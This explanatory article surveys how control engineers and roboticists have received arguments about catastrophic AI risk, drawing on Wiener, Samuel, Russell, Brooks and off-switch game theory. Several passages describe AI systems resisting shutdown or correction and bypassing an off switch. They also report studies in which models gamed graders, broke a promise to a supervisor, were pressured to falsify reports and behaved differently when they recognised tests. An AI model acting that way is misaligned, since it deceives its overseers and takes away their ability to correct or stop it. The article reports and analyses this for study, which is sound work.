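# How control engineers and roboticists have received arguments about catastrophic AI risk

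## The risk argument and the engineers who answered it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm to a whole society or to humanity, up to extinction. The researchers who argue that this risk is serious come mostly from computer science and philosophy, and much of their argument is about whether people could control a machine more capable than they are. Engineers were working on control long before this argument was made. They design autopilots, industrial robots, braking systems and chemical plants, and some decide whether these systems are safe enough to use.

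Some engineers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reject the argument. Others see it as a familiar engineering problem under new names, a view with roots in system safety, the discipline that Nancy Leveson did much to shape. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave one of the earliest warnings from within control theory.

### The argument in four premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate two ways in which AI might lead to extinction. In one, people misuse an AI system or have an accident with it, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon. In the other, the system pursues goals that clash with human interests and nobody can stop it. Control engineers have most to say about the machine that nobody can stop, and the case for worrying about one comes down to four premises:

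1. Machines may come to outperform people at most tasks.
2. The objectives of those machines may be wrong: what they pursue may differ from what their makers or users want.
3. Whatever its objective, a capable system has reasons to resist correction and to gather resources.
4. The first serious failure may be irreversible.

The premises are hedged, so the conclusion is only that a catastrophe is possible, and a critic can accept the whole argument and still think the probability is negligible.

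Premise 1 concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its successors. An AGI is a system that, like humans, performs well across a wide range of tasks. Many versions of the argument add that AI would improve rapidly. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it, and might soon far surpass human ability. Premise 1 can be true without rapid improvement. Speed matters more for premise 4, because slow improvement gives people time to notice and repair a fault.

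Premise 2 starts from the way engineers build such systems. A controller or learning system minimises or maximises some quantity, its objective function, and ignores anything the designer left out of that function. Swoboda and colleagues give the usual illustration, King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. In a textbook version, a cleaning robot scores points for each gram of dirt it collects, so it earns more by tipping the dirt back onto the floor and collecting it again than by leaving the room clean. AI researchers call this mismatch between the stated objective and the intended one misalignment.

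The reasoning behind premise 3 is called instrumental convergence, and its best-known statements come from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. With almost any final goal, a system will fail if someone switches it off or rewrites the goal, and more money, computing power or knowledge would usually help it succeed. Staying switched on, keeping the same goal and acquiring resources are therefore useful steps towards nearly any goal, and a system that plans well enough would find them without any survival instinct or ill will. However, the thesis is conditional. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, state it for an agent that is "sufficiently goal-directed". A thermostat has a target but no model of a world in which someone might remove it, so the argument does not imply that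 it would resist removal. An engineer can therefore accept the logic of premise 3 and deny that any machine worth building would meet the condition.

Premise 4 conflicts most with engineering habit. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and designers changed the next aircraft. If the first serious failure is a loss of control, nobody may be able to change anything afterward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition covers both systems that actively undermine the people overseeing them and people passively ceding control. A society could hand over one decision after another, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until it could no longer follow or reverse them. That route to an irreversible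 failure does not depend on premise 3.

Premises 2 and 3 can be tested by experiment, at least in part. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 recent studies on eight properties that bear on loss of control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and reward hacking (scoring well by gaming the measure). For each study, three authors independently judged whether the test measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. The team concluded that the evidence overall makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Self-preservation and strategic deception each received this grade. Two studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is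 and where it is running) leaned slightly against.

The review included studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, and the grade was still weak. However, the studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, already a generation behind when the review appeared, and none scored high on carrying over to real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could score high on this for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of escape would involve letting something escape. Engineers who are used to testing a part until it breaks will find it uncomfortable to reason without such tests.

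### What control means to an engineer

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that writing on AI loss of control often leaves "control" undefined. Control engineers have a working account of control in feedback control, which means steering a process by measuring its state, comparing the measurement with a target and correcting the difference.

A heating system with a thermostat has all the parts. The sensor is a thermometer that measures the room's temperature. The controller compares the reading with the temperature set on the dial and determines how much heat is needed. The boiler and radiators are the actuator, the part that acts on the world. The room is the controlled process, which control engineers call the plant. Cold weather is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the process away from its target.

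A little arithmetic shows what the loop buys. Suppose the controller supplies heat in proportion to the error, *K*(*r* − *T*), where *r* is the target, *T* the room temperature and *K* the strength of the response. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoors and outdoors, *k*(*T* − *T*out). The temperature settles where the two are equal:

*T* = (*K* × *r* + *k* × *T*out) / (*K* + *k*)

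With *K* nine times *k*, a target of 20°C and an outdoor temperature of 0°C, the room settles at 18°C. If the outdoor temperature drops to −10°C, the room falls to 17°C. Without feedback, a heater left at its old setting would let the room fall to 8°C. The controller works without a weather forecast or a theory of why the room is cooling.

The sum also shows that the room never quite reaches 20°C. A larger *K* narrows the gap, but if the thermometer responds late, a controller with a large *K* keeps heating after the room is warm and keeps cutting the heat after it is cold, so the temperature swings back and forth. Much of control theory consists of proving that a given loop will not oscillate like this.

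All of it rests on assumptions about the room. Heat leaks out at a rate set by physics, regardless of the thermostat's goal. If an AI system takes the place of the room and its overseers take the place of the controller, tests and monitoring are the sensor, and retraining and shutdown are the actuators. Premise 3 then describes a controlled process that, unlike the room, can take its controller into account. There is some evidence of this on the sensor side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models increasingly identify certain tasks as tests and behave differently on them than in ordinary use.

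The same house can illustrate the terms safety engineers use. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in bad enough conditions, such as a broken boiler when there is water in the pipes and a hard frost is coming. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification. It differs from safety because a thermometer can read accurately for twenty years and the pipes can still freeze if the specification put it above the kitchen stove. An operating domain is the set of stated conditions for which engineers have designed and approved a system, such as outdoor temperatures down to −15°C with the windows shut. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system has a required property. This might take an afternoon for a thermostat, but it can take years for a safety-critical system, which is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property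 or the environment.

### The communities and what each accepts as proof

Control theorists design controllers and prove theorems about them. They are satisfied by a proof that a loop stays stable, or that some quantity stays within bounds, for every disturbance up to a stated size. The proof applies to a model of the aircraft or reactor, and measurements are needed to check whether the real one behaves like the model.

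Roboticists give little weight to theorems and not much more to filmed demonstrations, since the team making the film chose the floor, the lighting and the take. They are persuaded by a robot doing its job repeatedly in a place that nobody set up for it.

System safety engineers work on the whole arrangement of hardware, software, operators, managers and regulators. They produce an analysis of which hazards exist, which constraints prevent each of them, and who or what enforces those constraints. They judge the analysis by whether it identifies dangerous interactions before they cause an accident, including accidents in which every component worked as specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one of the field's methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), among the approaches that researchers have already applied to AI. STPA is Leveson's method of finding hazards by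 studying who controls what and how that control can fail.

Avionics and automotive safety engineers build and certify flight computers and the electronics that brake and steer cars, and they have to satisfy standards and regulators. Commercial aviation aims to keep the chance of a failure that would bring down the aircraft below about one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so no test programme can demonstrate the figure directly. Certification instead relies on redundancy, analysis of how parts fail, and a documented trail from each requirement to the design and tests that meet it. Engineers in several industries gather such evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

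Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, mostly rely instead on benchmarks and other evaluations, and on red teams, groups who attack a model in search of weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. An avionics engineer would expect an established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, but the report says that none exists for AI.

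### What surveys show about opinion

A team at University College London (UCL) ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with funding from the Responsible AI UK programme. The results first appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and kept 4,260 responses for analysis. In one open-ended question, the team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk, a figure usually quoted as 3%. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

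It is easy to read too much into the 3%, mainly because respondents named their greatest worry rather than estimating a probability. The team also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%. Since one answer could fall under several headings, the two groups together make up between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers. Karanam, who did most of the coding, also cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% is not the full story.

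Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) did ask for probabilities in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. That narrower event cannot be more likely, so the wording clearly affected the answers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions presupposed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

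Both surveys have the same defect for this subject, because neither recruited specifically from robotics or control. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their names from four categories of the preprint repository arXiv, covering artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. Engineers who had posted a paper in one of those categories could have been invited, but the results do not report their answers separately. Grace and colleagues recruited from six AI conferences and journals, none of them devoted to robotics or control.

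Nobody appears to have published a survey of roboticists or control engineers, as a group, about catastrophic AI risk. The nearest is Walsh (2017), *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, which surveyed 101 robotics experts who were either authors from a leading robotics conference or fellows of the main professional society. Walsh asked them about jobs, and about when a computer might carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey bears only on premise 1. The roboticists' median date for a 50% chance was 2065, compared with 2061 for 200 AI researchers and 2039 for readers of a news website. So in early 2017 roboticists as a group were hardly more sceptical about machine capability than AI researchers, whatever the best-known roboticists were writing at the time. After nine years of AI progress, the dates are a poor guide to what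 either group would answer now.

IMechE's *THE PROMISE AND PERIL OF AI* reports a poll of working engineers, 125 readers of the magazine of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Reduced human oversight was the main concern, at 66%, and 54.1% were uncomfortable with AI making critical decisions in engineering projects. The published results include no question on catastrophe, but one respondent raised it, writing that the long-term outcomes "could well be terminal for humanity in its present form".

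That leaves the books, essays, papers and interviews in which individual engineers have taken a position. These over-represent people who chose to speak, and such self-selection can change a result a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median estimate of around 50% among the audience before a debate-style event at Harvard, on a question adapted from the one that drew 5% from AI researchers. Differences in wording and date explain some of the gap, but so does the audience's choice to attend an event about AI extinction. Engineers who write essays against the idea have selected themselves in much the same way, and published statements leave out colleagues who never thought it worth an essay.

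## The warning from within control theory

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener helped design an anti-aircraft gun. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, describes how Wiener and several colleagues developed a science of feedback systems during that work. Wiener named it cybernetics. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago on the possible consequences of cybernetic machines, and the journal *Science* published it the following May.

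*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-scale risks from AI, lists the writers Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek and the computing pioneer Alan Turing as people who worried about machines before Wiener. It credits Wiener with tracing the danger to the difficulty of giving a machine the purpose people actually have, which is premise 2 of the modern argument.

### Speed and purpose

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, treats the person supervising a machine as the controller in a feedback loop, who must be able to change what the machine does and know in time that a change is necessary. Wiener compared the loss of timely information to ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but patients cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. Similarly, a driver with working brakes will still hit a wall if they see it too late.

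A machine can do damage before its supervisor knows to stop it, even if it is no cleverer than the supervisor. Wiener's example is a bottle factory run to maximize productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Machines that learn make the delay worse. The simplest game-playing programs of the time scored possible moves using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won and mobility. A learning program also reviewed past games and looked for the weights that best matched its wins. Wiener reported that such checkers programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, although they were clumsy in the endgame. The programmer knew exactly how the weights changed, but might not know the purpose of a particular move. Wiener granted that people could perhaps understand any machine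 eventually, but doubted they would do so before it had finished acting.

Wiener's argument about purpose starts from folk tales and ghost stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. The programmers would have to use a war game, and if its rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, its goal had better be "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

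A wrong purpose and a fast machine are dangerous mainly in combination. If the purpose is wrong but the machine is slow, the owner sees the bottles piling up and changes the program. Premise 4 also applies to the war machine, since nobody could learn from its first mistake.

Premise 3 is mostly missing from Wiener's article. He describes people correcting machines too late, but not machines resisting correction. He came closest to that idea when he compared machines to slaves, writing that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. This comparison is the weakest part of the article because a slave has interests of his own from the start, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

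### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, published a reply in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces its central passage. A machine "does not possess a will", Samuel wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers portrayed Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, opposed by IBM's expert.

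Samuel was right that the machine has no will, but this does little to weaken Wiener's argument, because the bottle factory in his example has no will either. The point about responsibility also holds, because if the machine's goals come from people, people are to blame when the goals are bad.

The claim that nothing comes out of a program that nobody put in is true only in the narrow sense that the program and its inputs determine its moves. The programmer may not have foreseen those moves, or been able to. Wiener had rejected the same claim at the start of his lecture, and a checkers program that beats its author is a good counterexample.

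Samuel conceded more than he seems to have noticed in his remark about subsidiary intentions. These are intermediate goals that a machine derives from the goal it was given, which are the subject of premise 3. Samuel's reassurance was that the programmer wrote the rules for deriving them. That was reasonable for a program with a handwritten list of factors to weigh, but much less so for a modern AI model, whose developers specify a training procedure and then run tests to find out what the model does.

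Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he still held this view almost twenty years later. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's later preoccupation with the dangers of automation as almost paranoid and his fears as "largely unjustified". Samuel was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been far more relaxed, partly because he thought computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Samuel faulted him for that too, because he thought computers had become more capable than Wiener first expected, though less dangerous than he later feared. Two decades without disaster are some evidence against an urgent version of the warning, but Wiener had set no date, and few computers in 1981 could take fast, irreversible actions on a large scale.

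Two later roboticists expected machines to overtake people but disagreed about whether to welcome it. Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that growing computing power would let machines match human intelligence within about half a century. He regarded them as humanity's offspring, and was content for people to fade away like elderly parents once their descendants no longer needed them. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, saw the prospect as a threat in *March of the Machines* (1997). He imagined that by 2050 machines would run the world and keep humans for their labour, and warned that people would have no reliable way to stay in charge of something more intelligent than themselves. Both books are mainly about premise 1. Warwick went almost directly from greater intelligence to domination,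 whereas Wiener had at least described how things could go wrong while machines were still rather stupid.

### A heater that warms its thermometer

Wiener's problem of purpose is easier to judge with numbers. Imagine a heater that can direct warmth anywhere in a room, including at its own thermometer. The designer wants the room at 21°C and programs the heater to minimise this cost:

cost = (reading − 21)² + 0.1 × energy used

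The room starts at 15°C, and the heater can do one of three things.

| Action | Energy used | Thermometer reading | Room temperature | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 15°C | 15°C | 36 |
| Warm the room | 6 | 21°C | 21°C | 0.6 |
| Warm only the thermometer | 0.1 | 21°C | 15°C | 0.01 |

The heater can meet its goal with the least energy by warming only the thermometer, which leaves the room cold. Every component works to specification, and the goal is exactly the one the designer wrote down. Changing the price of energy would not help, because warming the room would still take 60 times as much energy as warming the thermometer.

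The thermostat in the previous section could not go wrong in this way because it only decided how much heat to send to the radiators. The problem arises when a system searches for the easiest way to reduce its cost function and the designer has overlooked one of the available ways.

A control engineer would probably find the example a bit silly and easy to fix. The obvious fix is better sensing, though adding thermometers is a poor way to get it. If the cost function includes the error on every thermometer, and each takes 0.1 units of energy to warm separately, the designer needs more than 60 of them before warming the room gives a lower cost. One thermometer that only the room's air can warm would be better. The engineer could also add a constraint, such as a ban on directing heat within a metre of the sensor, or redesign the heater so that its warmth goes only to the radiators and it can't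 heat the sensor directly.

These fixes are enough if the designer can list the ways the reading might differ from the actual temperature, and if somebody will notice a cold room in time to deal with anything missing from the list. A domestic heater easily meets both conditions. They are harder to meet when a system can find actions its designers never thought of, or when the goal is something like honesty, which no instrument can measure. A developer then has to rely on a grader's judgement of whether an answer is honest, and a convincing falsehood can raise the grade just as a puff of warm air raises the reading.

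### Russell's diagnosis

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the whole approach to AI is at fault. His 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, which mostly answers sceptics about AI risk, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Russell calls this model "simply bad engineering" because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.

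*Human Compatible*, the book from which Russell adapted the article, extends the charge to other fields. Control theorists design controllers that minimise a cost function, economists design policies to maximise utility or welfare, and AI researchers build systems that maximise reward. In each case someone outside the system supplies the objective, and the theory treats it as known.

Russell's criticism is a fair description of the textbooks, but it is less fair to what engineers do. An engineer who designs a controller by minimising a cost function will normally run it, dislike something about the result and change the cost function, so the objective is fixed only for the controller. Revising the objective this way depends on the system not resisting adjustment and on early mistakes being survivable, so the criticism matters most where premises 3 and 4 hold.

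Economists also have a partial defence. They have long studied how a company can get an employee to act in its interest when no contract covers every situation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out this parallel in *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote. But they note that an employee arrives with separate interests, while a robot's misalignment comes from the designer's inability to specify the right reward for every situation in advance.

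Russell's remedy is to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. The machines then treat what people do as evidence of their preferences.

Even slight uncertainty about the objective can be enough to make the heater warm the room. Suppose it assigns some probability *p* to the possibility that the owner cares about the room's temperature and not just the thermometer reading. Warming only the thermometer then has an expected cost of 36*p* + 0.01, because the room is still 6 degrees too cold. Warming the room costs 0.6 in either case, so it is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 1.6%. However, this works only if the designer included the room's temperature as a possible objective, because an omitted possibility gets a probability of zero.

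### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the idea to shutdown. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*, which the human knows and the robot does not. The robot aims to maximize the value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

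Suppose the robot believes there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 8. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. In general its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

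Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0) }

The robot's incentive to keep the switch working is the smaller of two amounts, the expected benefit the human lets through and the expected harm the human blocks. Neither can be negative, so a robot facing a rational human never has a reason to disable the switch. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, it has a reason to keep the switch working.

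The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about whether the action is good. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would learn nothing from the shutdown, and if it expected the action to be worthwhile, it would do better to prevent the shutdown.

The result weakens once the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the driverless car taking them to preschool. They model a human who errs mostly on unimportant choices, but a constant error rate shows the effect more simply. With the numbers above, waiting remains the better option as long as the human makes the wrong choice less than a third of the time. If the robot learns enough about what the human wants to be 99% sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7,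 and waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. The robot defers because it is uncertain, so it has less reason to defer as it learns. This is a problem when the robot's confidence is unjustified, which is the case the off switch is meant for.

Designers cannot keep the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In the paper's simulations, maintaining a given incentive to defer sacrificed more value when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn only from whether the human presses the switch. A robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the game for arbitrary beliefs and for irrational humans.

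A further limit appears when the machine knows things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate it with an AI assistant that helps somebody delete files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

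| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this best policy, the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares the user's interests exactly.

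The user gains from this, so it is hardly a rebellion, but the worry is that an outside observer could not easily tell the difference. Obvious fixes can also backfire. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often. If the assistant can pass on everything it observes, the human can safely make every decision, but passing on everything becomes less realistic as the assistant knows more.

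All of these results assume a machine that already aims to benefit the human. Developers currently have no way to install that goal directly. They train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader plays the role of the heater's thermometer. The grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Do current models pursue the grade?

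A model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of one model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and a developer that prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If each copy then writes code in the style it has learned that the grader likes, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

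The opposing preference is necessary because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and adopt the style to please them. The team planted the beliefs through training rather than stating them in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test.

They applied the method to four successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as the run went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer, the models' choice of side changed much less.

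Coding style is harmless, so the team also tried honesty. In one test the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
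|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late model broke the promise before it saw any documents, so the planted belief did not create the dishonesty. The 9% is striking because the late model could keep its word, and mostly did when it had learned that the grader would reward it for doing so. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

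There is reasonable evidence that the method measures what it is supposed to. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party, although it did poorly with the model trained to please users. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. On one coding-style measure, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original version to 86 in the trained version of one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

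The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short programming tasks, and o3 is now several generations old. The models were also unfinished, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a released product breaks promises. The evidence for newer systems is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

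The control engineer's fixes only partly apply here. A more accurate grader removes some of the rewards for bad behaviour, just as a better-placed thermometer removes some of a heater's errors. But a model that correctly predicts what an accurate grader will reward will score as well as a model that has the aims its developers intended, so Højmark and colleagues warn that training may be unable to penalise the difference. The difference would appear in use, when the grader is absent or the model predicts that it is.

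## Roboticists who reject the argument

Rodney Brooks thinks nobody will ever build the kind of machine that Wiener and Russell worry about, one that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Brooks ran the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks (2017) made his case in a long essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI.

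### Four predictions

The essay takes aim at four separate predictions, and Brooks thinks some of them are much worse than others.

| Prediction | What it supposes | Brooks's verdict in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | Machines that operate in the world much as living beings do | Possible in principle, but very far off, and people may not be clever enough to build it |
| The singularity | A machine better than people at AI research keeps improving itself | Often held like a religious belief |
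| Misaligned values | A superhumanly capable machine that does not share human values | No such machine could come to exist |
| Malevolent machines | A machine that takes a dislike to people and destroys them | Even more wrong, and a Hollywood fantasy |

The malevolent machine matters least, because none of the risk argument's four premises requires ill will. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made this point in 2016, a year before Brooks's essay, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher who thought the danger overblown. The risk they described comes from releasing an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with effects that may be unpredictable and irreversible.

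Brooks's objections to general AI and the singularity are about timing. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, so programs that rewrite themselves were a long way off. That evidence is out of date, because AI models now write and repair whole programs. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports real progress in coding assistants, although he considers this a narrow use. He also pointed out that biologists had known the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years and still could not simulate the worm. This is evidence against achieving general AI by copying a human brain into a computer, but few people now expect it to arrive that way.

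An objection about timing, even if correct, does not refute the risk argument. Dafoe and Russell note that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book Etzioni was attacking, expressly does not claim that a breakthrough is near. They add that ignoring a danger because it is more than 25 years away would also mean ignoring climate change. Brooks could fairly reply that timing matters when nobody knows what the machine will look like, since an engineer in 1700 who tried to make aircraft safe would have wasted the effort.

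### Would the machine know better?

Brooks's objection to the argument about misaligned values is different because, if sound, it holds at any date. He quotes an unnamed proponent's example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which invents incredible technologies to turn all available matter into them. Brooks answers that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without also understanding "the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. When a reader challenged this in the comments, he argued that to take everything from people, the machine would have to trick them into handing over things they would not willingly give, so it would have to know what they want and need.

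That reasoning is partly right, since a machine that badly misread people would be bad at deceiving them. But a con artist also knows what the victim wants, and uses that knowledge to steal from them. The exchange ends with the reader conceding Brooks's point but replying that there was "still no impetus for the AI to care".

A little notation shows where the argument fails. Suppose a machine chooses its actions by planning. For each action *a* it predicts how likely each outcome *s* is, *P*(*s* | *a*), and it has a score for each outcome, *U*(*s*). It then picks the action with the highest value of

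Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

A better understanding of people improves the predictions *P* but doesn't change the scores *U*, which define the machine's goal. The heater in the previous section could have a perfect model of its cold owner, and warming only the thermometer would still be its easiest option. Better predictions can even make things worse, because they reveal more ways to get a high score.

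Russell answered Brooks by name in 2019, and called the behaviour that Brooks thinks impossible "inevitable" on Brooks's own description. He argues that if the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, whoever set the goal left out something that people value. The machine may be well aware of those problems, but they are "none of its concern". His reply relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. Some experimental evidence now supports this too. The o3 model in the previous section could keep its promise, but mostly did so only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

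Brooks's statement that such a machine would never arise "in any version of the real world" can be read as a claim about how engineers work, which makes his argument stronger. Engineers do not give a machine a fixed goal and then stop supervising it. If a machine understands people well enough to trick them, it also understands what they meant by a request for paperclips, and its makers can try to build it to act on that understanding. Russell's remedy, a machine that learns what people want, depends on the same understanding. On this reading, though, Brooks is predicting that engineers will get the goals right, not showing that the problem cannot arise.

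### Arguing with magic

Brooks also objects to the way people argue about future machines. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who sees it glow, play church music and display his own *Principia*. Because Newton has no idea how it works, he cannot tell what it is unable to do. He might not guess that it needs recharging, and he might wonder whether it can turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people treat superintelligence the same way. When he doubts a scenario, they tell him that he does not understand how powerful the machine will be. He responds, "That is not an argument," because nobody can refute a claim about a machine whose limits have not been stated.

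He has a point, and Russell sometimes argues like this. When people suggest just switching a dangerous machine off, Russell replies that a superintelligent one "will already have thought of that possibility" and prevented it. He compares switching it off to trying to beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But both players in Go have the same moves, while a machine in a locked room with a person by the plug may have no good move, however far ahead it thinks. To make the comparison work, Russell would have to say what the machine could do, such as copy itself elsewhere or persuade the person to leave the plug alone.

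Brooks's further claim that nothing in the universe is without limit does not refute the risk argument, which requires only a machine that outperforms people at the things that matter. The limit could lie well above human performance. Russell lists the appeal to limits among arguments that "hardly merit refutation", and asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

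Brooks's statements on this are hard to reconcile. He told one reader that people are machines made of biomolecules, so engineers could perhaps, in principle, build something as intelligent, but he told another that there is no evidence at all that superintelligent machines are possible. Yet a machine as capable as one good engineer would outperform any engineer at many jobs if it ran ten times as fast or in a thousand copies.

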